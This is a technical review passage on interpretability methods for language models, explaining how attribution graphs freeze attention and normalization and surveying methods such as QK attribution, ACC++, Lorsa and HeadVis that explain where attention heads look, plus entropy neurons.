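Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model must construct the acronym from the words in the prompt.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place (D first, then A, then G). These letter features promote a group of "say DAG" features and the output token. The words and the letter features are at different positions, so the edges between them run through the OV circuits of attention heads. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, for information that reaches it through attention heads without passing through another MLP. Other features, which represent being inside an acronym or following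 an N at the start of one, also raise the score for "DAG".

Ameisen and colleagues drew some of this structure by hand. For example, they merge three features that are active on "Digital" into one group. The features respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but on this prompt all that matters is that the word begins with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of each group's activations and measuring the effect on the other groups. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for the combination "DA", as the graph predicts.

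"National" has almost no influence on the output in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesize that it contributes mainly by influencing attention patterns, which their method does not explain. They don't say how, but one possibility is that something about "National", perhaps a match with the N after the bracket, steers attention heads away from the word. The prompt already contains the N, so the model has to skip the first word and read from the other three.

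"National" may also have little influence in the graph because the model can get everything it needs about the first word from the N after the bracket. The graph would look much the same under either explanation. The suppression experiments can't distinguish the two, because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns frozen in those as well. A better test would suppress the features on "National" twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention recomputed, and compare the effects on "DAG".

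Hanna and Ameisen describe features with a similar role in Qwen-3 models writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. In their account, features that mark the end of the first line regulate the model's attention to features for the rhyme. They tested this by deactivating the end-of-line features at the end of the first line, which should make the model miss the rhyme.

### The term that freezing removes

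Consider one head at one position, and write its output as $o=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, and $v_j$ is what the OV circuit would copy from there at full attention. For a small change in the input, the product rule gives

$$do = \sum_j \alpha_j\,dv_j + \sum_j v_j\,d\alpha_j$$

The sum with $dv_j$ is the content term, the effect of changing what the head copies while its attention weights stay the same. The sum with $d\alpha_j$ is the routing term, the effect of changing those weights. Freezing attention sets every $d\alpha_j$ to zero, which removes the routing term and leaves the content term unchanged.

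The weights come from scores $s_j$ through a softmax, $\alpha_j = e^{s_j}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Differentiating this gives

$$d\alpha_j = \alpha_j\Big(ds_j - \sum_k \alpha_k\,ds_k\Big)$$

The sum over $k$ covers all the positions the head can read, so a change in any one score changes every weight. Substituting this into the routing term and collecting what belongs to each score gives

$$\sum_j v_j\,d\alpha_j = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(v_j - o)\,ds_j$$

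Raising the score of position $j$ moves the head's output towards $v_j$ and away from the current mixture. The scores themselves come from a query $q$ at the reading position and a key $k_j$ at each available position:

$$ds_j = \frac{dq\cdot k_j + q\cdot dk_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where the $d$ under the root is the size of the head. Anything that changes the query can therefore change every score at once, and anything that changes a single key can change every weight.

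Suppose a head in the acronym prompt puts a weight of 0.6 on "Digital", 0.1 on "National" and 0.3 on the other tokens. Suppose also that, before weighting, the content at "Digital" adds 4 points to the feature for saying D and the content everywhere else adds nothing. The head then contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. "National" contributes 0.1 × 0 = 0, so it gets no edge through this head.

Now replace "National" with a word that is also worth nothing to the feature but has an attention score 2 points higher. Its unnormalized weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and after rescaling the weight on "Digital" drops to about 0.37. The head now contributes about 1.5 points instead of 2.4. With attention frozen, the predicted change is zero, and the whole 2.4 points go to "Digital". (These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that a head in the 18-layer model does this.)

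Leaving attention out of the stop-gradients would give only a linear estimate of the effect of changes in attention. In this example, the routing term would estimate the change as 0.1 × (0 − 2.4) × 2 = −0.48, about half of the real drop of 0.94, because the softmax is far from linear over a change of this size. The estimate is worst for heads that put nearly all their weight on one position. For these heads, $v_j - o$ is close to zero at that position and $\alpha_j$ is close to zero everywhere else, so the routing term almost vanishes, even though a large enough change in the scores could still move the head's attention to another position.

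The edges would also stop adding up, as they do under the gradient rule that Ali and colleagues analysed. If scores and content both average to zero, the discrepancy for that rule is twice their covariance under the attention weights. This covariance is the routing term with the scores themselves in place of their changes. The factor of two appears because a score is the product of a query and a key, and the rule assigns the full score to each.

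For a large change from the explained prompt to a baseline, there is a third term, $\sum_j \Delta\alpha_j\,\Delta v_j$, the interaction between attention and content. Freezing attention leaves out the sum of this term and the routing term, which equals the pure indirect effect with its sign reversed.

In a full graph, much of this missing influence acts on the edges between other nodes. If "National" helps set the attention weight on "Digital", it partly determines the size of the edge from "Digital" to the feature for saying D. An ordinary edge connects one source to one target, so it can't represent an effect on another edge.

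### Other gaps in the graphs

The missing attention effects are easy to confuse with two other limitations, error nodes and missing inactive features. Error nodes mark where the transcoder failed to reconstruct an MLP output. On one prompt, a request for malware in scrambled capitals, they made up nearly everything on the scrambled words. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although the model may depend on their being off. For example, features for "can't answer" have to be suppressed before the model will answer a question. A better transcoder would shrink the errors, and comparing similar prompts can reveal which inactive features to add, but neither would help with attention. The missing attention effects are also harder to notice, because the incoming edges of every node still add up to the right total. Ameisen and colleagues found that leaving them out made their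 graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, including induction and multiple-choice questions.

### What other methods hold fixed

Direct logit attribution needs to freeze only one nonlinear step, the final normalization denominator. But it measures only a component's direct effect on the logits, excluding any effect that passes through later layers.

Other methods freeze the same parts of the network as attribution graphs but explain a different target. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace back from a linear probe, a direction in the activations that separates, for example, toxic from harmless text. This method, which they call Concept-Targeted Attribution, can explain why a model has detected a toxic quotation in a harassment report even though the next word, "removed", is not toxic. Both this paper and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse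 Post-Training* (2025) list MLP nonlinearities among the frozen parts, alongside attention and normalization. This differs little from the approach of Ameisen and colleagues, whose backward pass also stops at the MLP outputs and who use transcoder features to trace effects through the MLPs.

Changing the target of an attribution graph changes which features it finds. In Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues removed the features that appeared only in the graph for the toxicity probe. The average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted next token never changed. Removing the features that appeared only in the graph for the next token changed that token every time and left the probe score at 101.8. But the probe reads the last token of the text, and the toxic words usually come earlier, so attention heads have to carry the information forward to it. Like a graph for a logit, the probe's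 graph does not show why the heads attend to those words.

Effects are harder to trace through the MLPs without a transcoder. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the output of individual heads through the gated MLPs of a Llama model, in which one set of numbers controls how much of another set passes through. It reuses the normalization scale and gate values from the original run. The heads' contributions then add up only approximately to the MLP's output, whereas error terms make the sum exact in attribution graphs.

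For image generators, Mazur and colleagues call tracing the causes of attention weights "a separate, harder problem" and leave it to future work.

A method can freeze attention weights and still assign credit to the query and key. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) hold attention weights, MLP activations and the normalization scale at their original values, but also pass credit back through the attention scores. Their algorithm, UNPACK, takes a head's credit for the output and divides it among the positions the head read, according to what each supplied. It then splits each position's share into equal thirds, one each for whatever wrote the content, the key and the query. This split is possible because a score is linear in the key when the query is fixed, and vice versa.

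GPT-2 small completes prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Earlier experiments had shown that certain heads steer the model away from the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. On these prompts, UNPACK ranked the steering heads first among the inputs to the queries, but only about tenth among the inputs to the keys.

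Chen and colleagues also measured how much credit the second "Bob" gets for predicting "Bob" again, compared with a name in the same place that doesn't repeat. A method that captures the steering should give the repeated name less credit. Repetition reduced the credit for copying by 89% under AttnLRP, a relevance-propagation method that propagates through the softmax, and by 67% under a variant that detaches attention. We would expect this difference if some of the steering runs through the queries, though nobody knows the correct percentage.

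UNPACK's credit for routing still differs from the routing term. The equal thirds are a convention, and Chen and colleagues say these shares measure contribution to the computation the model performed, which can differ from the effect of an intervention. In the invented example above, "National" supplies no content, so its position receives no credit and has none to pass to its key. Yet raising its score would cut the head's output by more than a third.

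| Method | Starts from | Held at original values | Credit for where heads look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | A logit | Final normalization denominator; later layers' responses | None |
| Attribution graphs | A logit or a feature's pre-activation | Attention patterns, normalization denominators, MLP outputs (crossed by transcoder features), reconstruction errors | None |
| Relevance propagation with detached attention | The model's output score | Attention patterns, normalization denominators | None |
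| UNPACK | A logit or any component | Attention patterns, normalization scale, MLP activations | A third to the query and a third to the key, for positions that supplied content |
| Concept-Targeted Attribution | A probe score | Attention, normalization, MLP nonlinearities (crossed by transcoder features) | None |

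## Explaining where attention heads look

Attribution graphs fail to explain the model's answer on some simple prompts. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the word "Sally" straight to the "Sally" logit. Another prompt asks in what year World War II ended, offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and ends with "Answer: (". The model answers "B", and the graph has an edge from "B" features on the token "B" to the "B" logit. Both graphs correctly show that the model copied its answer from earlier in the prompt, but they don't show why it copied from that token. The multiple-choice graph therefore leaves out how the model chose the right answer, and a model that wrongly answered "C" could have a graph of the same shape.

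*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends attribution graphs to explain where attention heads look. It splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, a method called QK attribution. It also identifies which heads carried each edge of the graph, so that a researcher knows which scores to examine.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

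A head's attention score before softmax is bilinear, meaning linear in the query-side and key-side vectors separately. If both vectors are sums, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part.

To write the vectors as sums, Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at every layer. An SAE resembles a transcoder, but it learns to reproduce its own input. For the reading position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, it gives

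$$x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n c_n g_n + b + e_j$$

Here $f_m$ and $g_n$ are the directions of the features active at the two positions, $a_m$ and $c_n$ are their activations, $b$ is a constant bias, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the parts that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is then

$$x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} = \sum_{m,n} a_m c_n\, f_m W_{QK}\, g_n^{\top} + \sum_m a_m f_m W_{QK}(b+e_j)^{\top} + \sum_n c_n (b+e_i) W_{QK}\, g_n^{\top} + (b+e_i) W_{QK} (b+e_j)^{\top}$$

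The first sum contains the pairs of features. The other terms pair a feature with the bias or error on the opposite side, or pair biases and errors with each other. All the terms together add up exactly to the score. If the model normalizes the residual stream before the head reads it, the researchers first replace that step with a linear version for that prompt, so the explanation of attention still relies on a simplified normalization step. With 100 active features on each side, there would be 10,000 feature pairs, so in practice a researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the largest ones.

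Suppose a head reads from three positions, one for each answer to the World War II question, with scores invented for illustration. The query feature "about to answer a multiple-choice question" and the key feature "correct answer" together add 3 points to the score of (B). The query-side bias and the "correct answer" feature add another 1.2. If (A) and (C) score zero, softmax gives (B) a weight of 0.97. In a text where the query feature is inactive, (B) would score 1.2 and its weight would be 0.62. The bias term makes the head favor correct answers in both cases, and the feature pair strengthens that preference when the query feature is active.

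Some terms in the expansion can be among the largest contributions to a single score but have no effect on where the head looks. A query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score (leaving normalization aside), and shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the softmax output.

### Finding the heads that carried an edge

A large model has hundreds of heads or more, so a researcher also needs to know which ones matter for a given edge. This is hard to determine in the original graphs because an edge is a sum over every path through the layers between its two features, and the sum doesn't show how much each path contributed. With $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, plus the residual stream, there are $(H+1)^L$ such paths. For 10 layers and 12 heads per layer, that is about 138 billion.

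Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that each edge runs between adjacent layers and crosses at most one attention layer. Several heads can still carry an edge in parallel, but no edge involves a chain of heads. The attention-mediated part of an edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is then a short sum:

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right)\cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

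Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, $O_hV_h$ is the OV circuit of head $h$, and the last factor is the attention weight between the two features' positions. Each term is the head loading of one head on that edge. The rest of the edge runs through the MLP layer or the residual stream.

The attention weight in this formula is still fixed at its value from the original run, so the edges still measure direct effects with attention held constant. A researcher explains the weight separately, by picking an edge, seeing which heads carried it, and opening the list of feature pairs for those heads.

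Kamath and colleagues tried two other ways of placing features between the attention layers: training SAEs on the attention layers' outputs, and using replacement layers called multi-token transcoders. Both methods accumulated reconstruction errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. SAEs on the residual stream have smaller errors overall, but they lose the linear path through each MLP layer that transcoders provide. An edge between SAE features on either side of an MLP relies on a gradient through the nonlinear function, so it may hold only very close to the original prompt.

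### Induction, opposites and multiple choice

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the final "Aunt". Their scores combine two heuristics, one that responds to any name and one that responds to names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on the heads with the highest loadings, roughly 3–10% of all the heads in the model. They scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits still received the original vector. The model then stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The experiment needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others, probably because some of the others otherwise compensate.

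The experiment changed the attention pattern and left the content alone, which is the reverse of what a frozen-attention graph does. If the cause is the feature on "Sally" and the mediator is the attention of the chosen heads, the measured change is $Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$, which is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. If those heads' attention had been frozen, the same intervention would have had no effect.

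The induction mechanism also needs an earlier head to copy information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found many edges between these two tokens, most connecting an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. The same few heads carried nearly all the strong edges. Their scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and, on the key side, "title preceding name" features, which respond to words like "Aunt" and "Mr."

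Most attention scores have more than one source. For example, when a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" ends with "Aunt Mary", the model answers "Sue". Query features for "Mary" match key features for the token after "Mary", and query features for names of aunts and uncles also match key features for such names. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little. The head therefore adds up at least two independent matches, and Kamath and colleagues call even this picture "a dramatic oversimplification".

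For the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), the original graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. Anthropic researchers had suspected in earlier work that special heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but they couldn't confirm this or explain what activates them. Head loadings show that a limited group of heads carries these edges. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side of these heads, the model became much less likely to answer *grand* and began to answer *petit* itself, or near-synonyms such as *peu* and *faible*. Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

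For the World War II question, the key side of the important heads contains "correct answer" features, which interact with features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due and with the query-side bias, as in the invented example. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of (B), and in some runs also added them to the tokens of (A) or (C). They report that the changes in the model's answer supported this mechanism.

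This leaves open how the model marks 1945 as correct. In the graph, features for 1945 appear to combine with features for the end of World War II, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues could not trace the mechanism further. An explanation of attention can therefore be sound without showing how the model uses its knowledge of history.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

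The clearest case of a model's answer depending on where its attention heads look involves a simpler question. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and when "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to compute the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

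They traced the "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Each feature is active on only one of the two prompts. Both get strong input from general noun features and banana features at the "banana" token. The mixture of these input features differs somewhat between the prompts, but the difference doesn't explain why one prompt activates the "plausible" feature and the other activates the "discordant" feature.

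Different groups of heads carry the edges. Kamath and colleagues call them concordance heads and discordance heads. In both groups, color features on the query side interact with banana features on the key side. Banana with yellow raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and banana with red does the opposite. Whichever group attends to "banana" then applies its own OV circuit, which produces the feature for plausible properties in the concordance heads and the feature for discordant statements in the discordance heads.

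In the "yellow" prompt, the researchers then suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even when the intervention was moderate in strength. Scaling the output of a single head of either type was also enough to change an answer. These experiments show that a change in attention can reverse the model's answer. They don't show that attention is the only route by which the color affects the answer, since the researchers didn't intervene on any other route.

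Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that all of these aspects have to be right for the model to accept it, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 without doing the multiplication.

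The same heads seem to check arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". From the token "23", the concordance heads attend more to the second number when the sum is right, and the discordance heads attend more to it when the sum is wrong. The query side has a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5. Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model computes the sum before judging it.

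With attention frozen, the graphs for the two banana prompts accurately show banana features contributing to "plausible" in one and to "discordant" in the other. But the color in the question determines which heads read from "banana", and the frozen edges leave out that influence. This is close to the extreme case described earlier, in which freezing attention recovers none of the effect.

### What a decomposed score leaves unexplained

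A head's attention weight on one position depends on its scores for every position, but QK attribution explains the scores one at a time. In the invented multiple-choice example, suppose (C) also carries the "correct answer" feature. The score of (B) is still 4.2 and comes from the same feature pairs, but its weight falls from 0.97 to about 0.50. A researcher has to look at the score of (C) to find out why.

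The same problem applies to the acronym "NDAG". If "National" affects the answer by competing with "Digital" for attention, its influence will not appear in the feature pairs for "Digital". Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for every position, including negative contributions, and they found some inhibitory effects by inspecting them. But they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

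Their analysis also mostly ignores position. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on where the tokens are. The attention score then depends on information that is not in the residual stream, so the expansion above does not quite apply. This probably matters for induction. If a text mentions several people with titles, the head at "Sally" should attend to the title immediately before the name, but matching "first name" with "title" doesn't distinguish that title from the others.

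In a 2025 review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on open models. They added that attribution graphs often contain so many error nodes that the nodes block the important circuits. Other groups have since tried other ways of explaining attention.

### Retraining the model to use less attention

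One difficulty is that so many heads take part in each edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* deals with this by changing the model. The method adds a gate to each connection between two tokens in each head. The gate is open with probability $\sigma(q_i^{\top}k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors, and a closed gate sets the connection to exactly zero. Further training then minimizes the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the model's loss on ordinary text stays below a target:

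$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad CE \le \tau$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, $CE$ is the loss for predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is the target.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, far fewer than one per token in each head, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with an original loss of 3.48. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with an original 2.25. When copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 heads in the original model.

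One way to measure how much a head contributes to an edge in an attribution graph is to recompute the edge with that head blocked and subtract the result from the original. This works for edges of any length, so it doesn't require features at every layer, but it takes a separate calculation for each component. In the sparse GPT-2, most components have an effect of exactly zero, and the time to compute one graph fell from several hours to several minutes. On average, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model.

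For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. The researchers traced the five heads' query vectors mainly to features for bracketed tokens, and their key vectors to features for "opposite" and "large". They consider this consistent with the antonym mechanism that Kamath and colleagues found. However, the "opposite" features that Kamath and colleagues suppressed were on the query side, not the key side. Both findings may be right, since the models and prompts differ.

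The main drawback is that the explanation applies to the retrained model. The original model has a similar loss and similar benchmark scores but may solve a problem differently, and the retrained model's much smaller circuits suggest that in some respects it does. Someone who wants to know why a deployed model gave a particular answer would have to deploy the sparse version instead. The method also has not yet produced attribution graphs for OLMo, because training the transcoders for a model of that size was too expensive.

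### Tracing the attention weight itself

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, leave the model as it is and explain the attention weight after softmax. Their method, ACC++, uses one ordinary run of the model, with no second prompt and no trained features. In place of features it uses the singular value decomposition of a head's query-key matrix, which splits the score into matched pairs of directions:

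$$\text{score} = \sum_k (x_i\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction that the head reads on the query side, $v_k$ is the paired direction on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the match. A candidate signal is what one earlier component, such as a head or an MLP layer, writes along one of these directions.

The method estimates each signal's contribution to the attention weight by adding up gradients between the state without the signals and the state with them. It then removes the strongest signals one by one, recomputing the whole softmax each time, until the weight drops below a threshold. A signal that raises every score equally gets no credit, because removing it leaves the weights unchanged. Franco and colleagues also show how to fold rotary position embeddings into the vectors, so each head needs only one matrix, whatever the distance between tokens.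 The method therefore accounts for competition between positions and for positional information, both of which QK attribution leaves out.

ACC++ builds a circuit for each prompt by working back repeatedly from the heads that affect the answer to the components that steered their attention. When Gemma-2 2B has to name the person who receives a gift, the circuits have on average 87 components and 215 connections. The method's predecessor, which used a linear approximation in place of the softmax, produced circuits with 688 components and 7,086 connections.

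These circuits show that a head can do the same thing for different reasons. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the recipient's name to the output. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to her name because of this mark. When the recipient comes first in the pair, the mark doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. An explanation with attention frozen would show only that head 9.9 copies a name in both cases.

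The descriptions of these signals are less certain than the signals themselves. A language model writes a description of each signal, and another judges whether it fits texts where the signal is strong better than random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test only separates meaningful descriptions from noise, so a signal can pass with a rather poor description. The threshold for the attention weight comes from a rule of thumb. If an MLP layer wrote a signal, ACC++ does not trace what caused it to do so, whereas an attribution graph could continue through the MLP's features.

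### Replacing the attention heads

All of these methods explain the model's heads, but a head may be the wrong unit. In attention superposition, a model spreads one behavior over several heads or packs several behaviors into one, so the scores of a single head can be misleading.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a replacement, called Lorsa, for each attention layer. Each Lorsa head can write in only one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at any token. For Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa has about 32,000 heads per layer in place of the original 32, and 128 of them are active per token. Each replacement layer has 512 million parameters, eight times as many as the original, and training used 800 million tokens of text.

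The smaller units can be quite specific. For "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to. In an automated test on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, scoring higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3.

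Lorsa heads compute their own attention patterns, so researchers can ask why a particular unit attends where it does. Many earlier replacements did not allow this. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes several attempts at Anthropic. Their multi-token transcoders combine the original model's attention patterns, and their SAEs for attention outputs work on the heads' results, so neither can explain a pattern even in principle. They also tried to reconstruct attention patterns from matched pairs of simple query and key features. However many features they trained, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the reconstruction captured, and the reconstruction remained poor.

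OpenMOSS, the team behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders to build a complete replacement model, in which every attention and MLP layer has an interpretable substitute. The release notes for the team's software library, *Llamascopium*, date these models to February 2026. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws their graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units appear as nodes, and selecting one shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention score. The graphs therefore include attention patterns, but these are the replacement model's patterns. They may not explain the original model's attention, because Lorsa is trained only to match the output of each attention layer, and two layers can give the same output while attending for different reasons.

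Researchers disagree about how common attention superposition is. He and colleagues report that about a quarter of their units are spread over several of the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues found that when they tied each feature to a single head, two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same accuracy, which they took as evidence for superposition. A later Anthropic paper, *HeadVis* (2026), states that no example has been confirmed yet in a real language model. It applies a stricter standard, requiring a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. One Lorsa head that He and colleagues describe, which handles induction for the word "you", is split about equally between two original heads, but both are recognizable induction heads on their own.

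### One head across many texts

The methods described so far explain attention on one prompt at a time. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying what a head does across many texts, with QK attributions available for any pair of tokens.

Luger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the head that selects the answer in the World War II prompt. None of the texts on which this head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head also helps with classifying sentiment and with dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it seems to match content that the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to produce such content. The features differ each time and are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. "Selects the correct answer" therefore describes what the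 head does on one prompt accurately but is much too narrow as a general description. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single general function, but they are not fully convinced because they have looked at only a handful of examples.

Even clear QK attributions may not give a rule that predicts how a head will behave on other inputs. Another head links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, which suggests that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

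A third head seems to attend to whatever doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, when one was somewhere else. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a", which has no obvious connection with either country. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that position from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08.

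All this takes a lot of manual work, and the tool, like QK attribution, misses competition between keys. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads do this, because they have studied only one query and one key at a time.

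## Fixed normalization and the neurons it hides

Some neurons work almost entirely by changing the normalization denominator, which QK attribution, attribution graphs and direct logit attribution all treat as fixed. The usual justification is that normalization only rescales a vector, so freezing the scale should lose little.

### Changing every score at once

The full formula for standard normalization, or LayerNorm, is

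$$\text{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, has no mean and no shift:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the denominator in both versions is proportional to the length of the vector (for LayerNorm, its length after subtracting the mean). A component that makes the final residual stream vector longer therefore shrinks every other component's contribution to the logits.

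Suppose the final vector has a norm of 10 and gives one token a logit 5 higher than that of the only other token, so softmax assigns it a probability of 0.993. A neuron then adds a vector of norm 7.5 at right angles to the first, in a direction that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps to zero. The norm rises to $\sqrt{10^2+7.5^2}=12.5$, so normalization shrinks the logit difference to 5 × 10/12.5 = 4 and the probability falls to 0.982.

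Direct logit attribution assigns zero to this neuron. In mediation analysis terms, the denominator is the mediator. The neuron's total effect on the lead is −1, all of it pure indirect effect.

The change in probability looks trivial, but the rival's probability has risen from 0.7% to 1.8%. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the leading token is correct, the neuron adds about 0.01 to the loss. If the rival is correct, the neuron saves about 1. It can't change which token comes first, because dividing all the scores by the same number keeps their order. (In LayerNorm, the shift $\beta$ doesn't shrink with the rest, so the order can change slightly.)

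### Entropy neurons

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy. Researchers had already noticed neurons in GPT-2 that seemed to affect entropy more than others. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how these entropy neurons work.

A neuron in the last MLP layer can affect the output only through the final normalization and the unembedding. Entropy neurons in this layer have large output weights but change every token's logit by nearly the same amount, which hardly changes the probabilities. They are unlikely to be as useless as this suggests, because training penalizes large weights and would otherwise tend to shrink theirs.

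To test whether the neurons act through the denominator, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value, a step called mean ablation. Let $x$ be the final residual stream vector, $x^{-i}$ the same vector after ablating neuron $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The total effect is

$$\text{TE}(i)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\mathcal{L}\big(\text{LN}(x)\,W_U\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(\text{LN}(x^{-i})\,W_U\big)\big|\Big]$$

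where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. For the direct effect, they kept the denominator from the original run:

$$\text{DE}(i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\mathcal{L}\big(\text{LN}(x)\,W_U\big)-\mathcal{L}\left(\left(\frac{x^{-i}-\mu(x^{-i})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta\right)W_U\right)\right|\right]$$

They computed the direct and total effects of six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it.

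The ratio $1-\text{DE}/\text{TE}$ estimates how much of a neuron's effect passes through the denominator. For entropy neurons it is about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. The estimate is rough because both effects are averages of absolute changes in loss. If the effects through a neuron's two routes have opposite signs, the direct effect can exceed the total, making the ratio negative.

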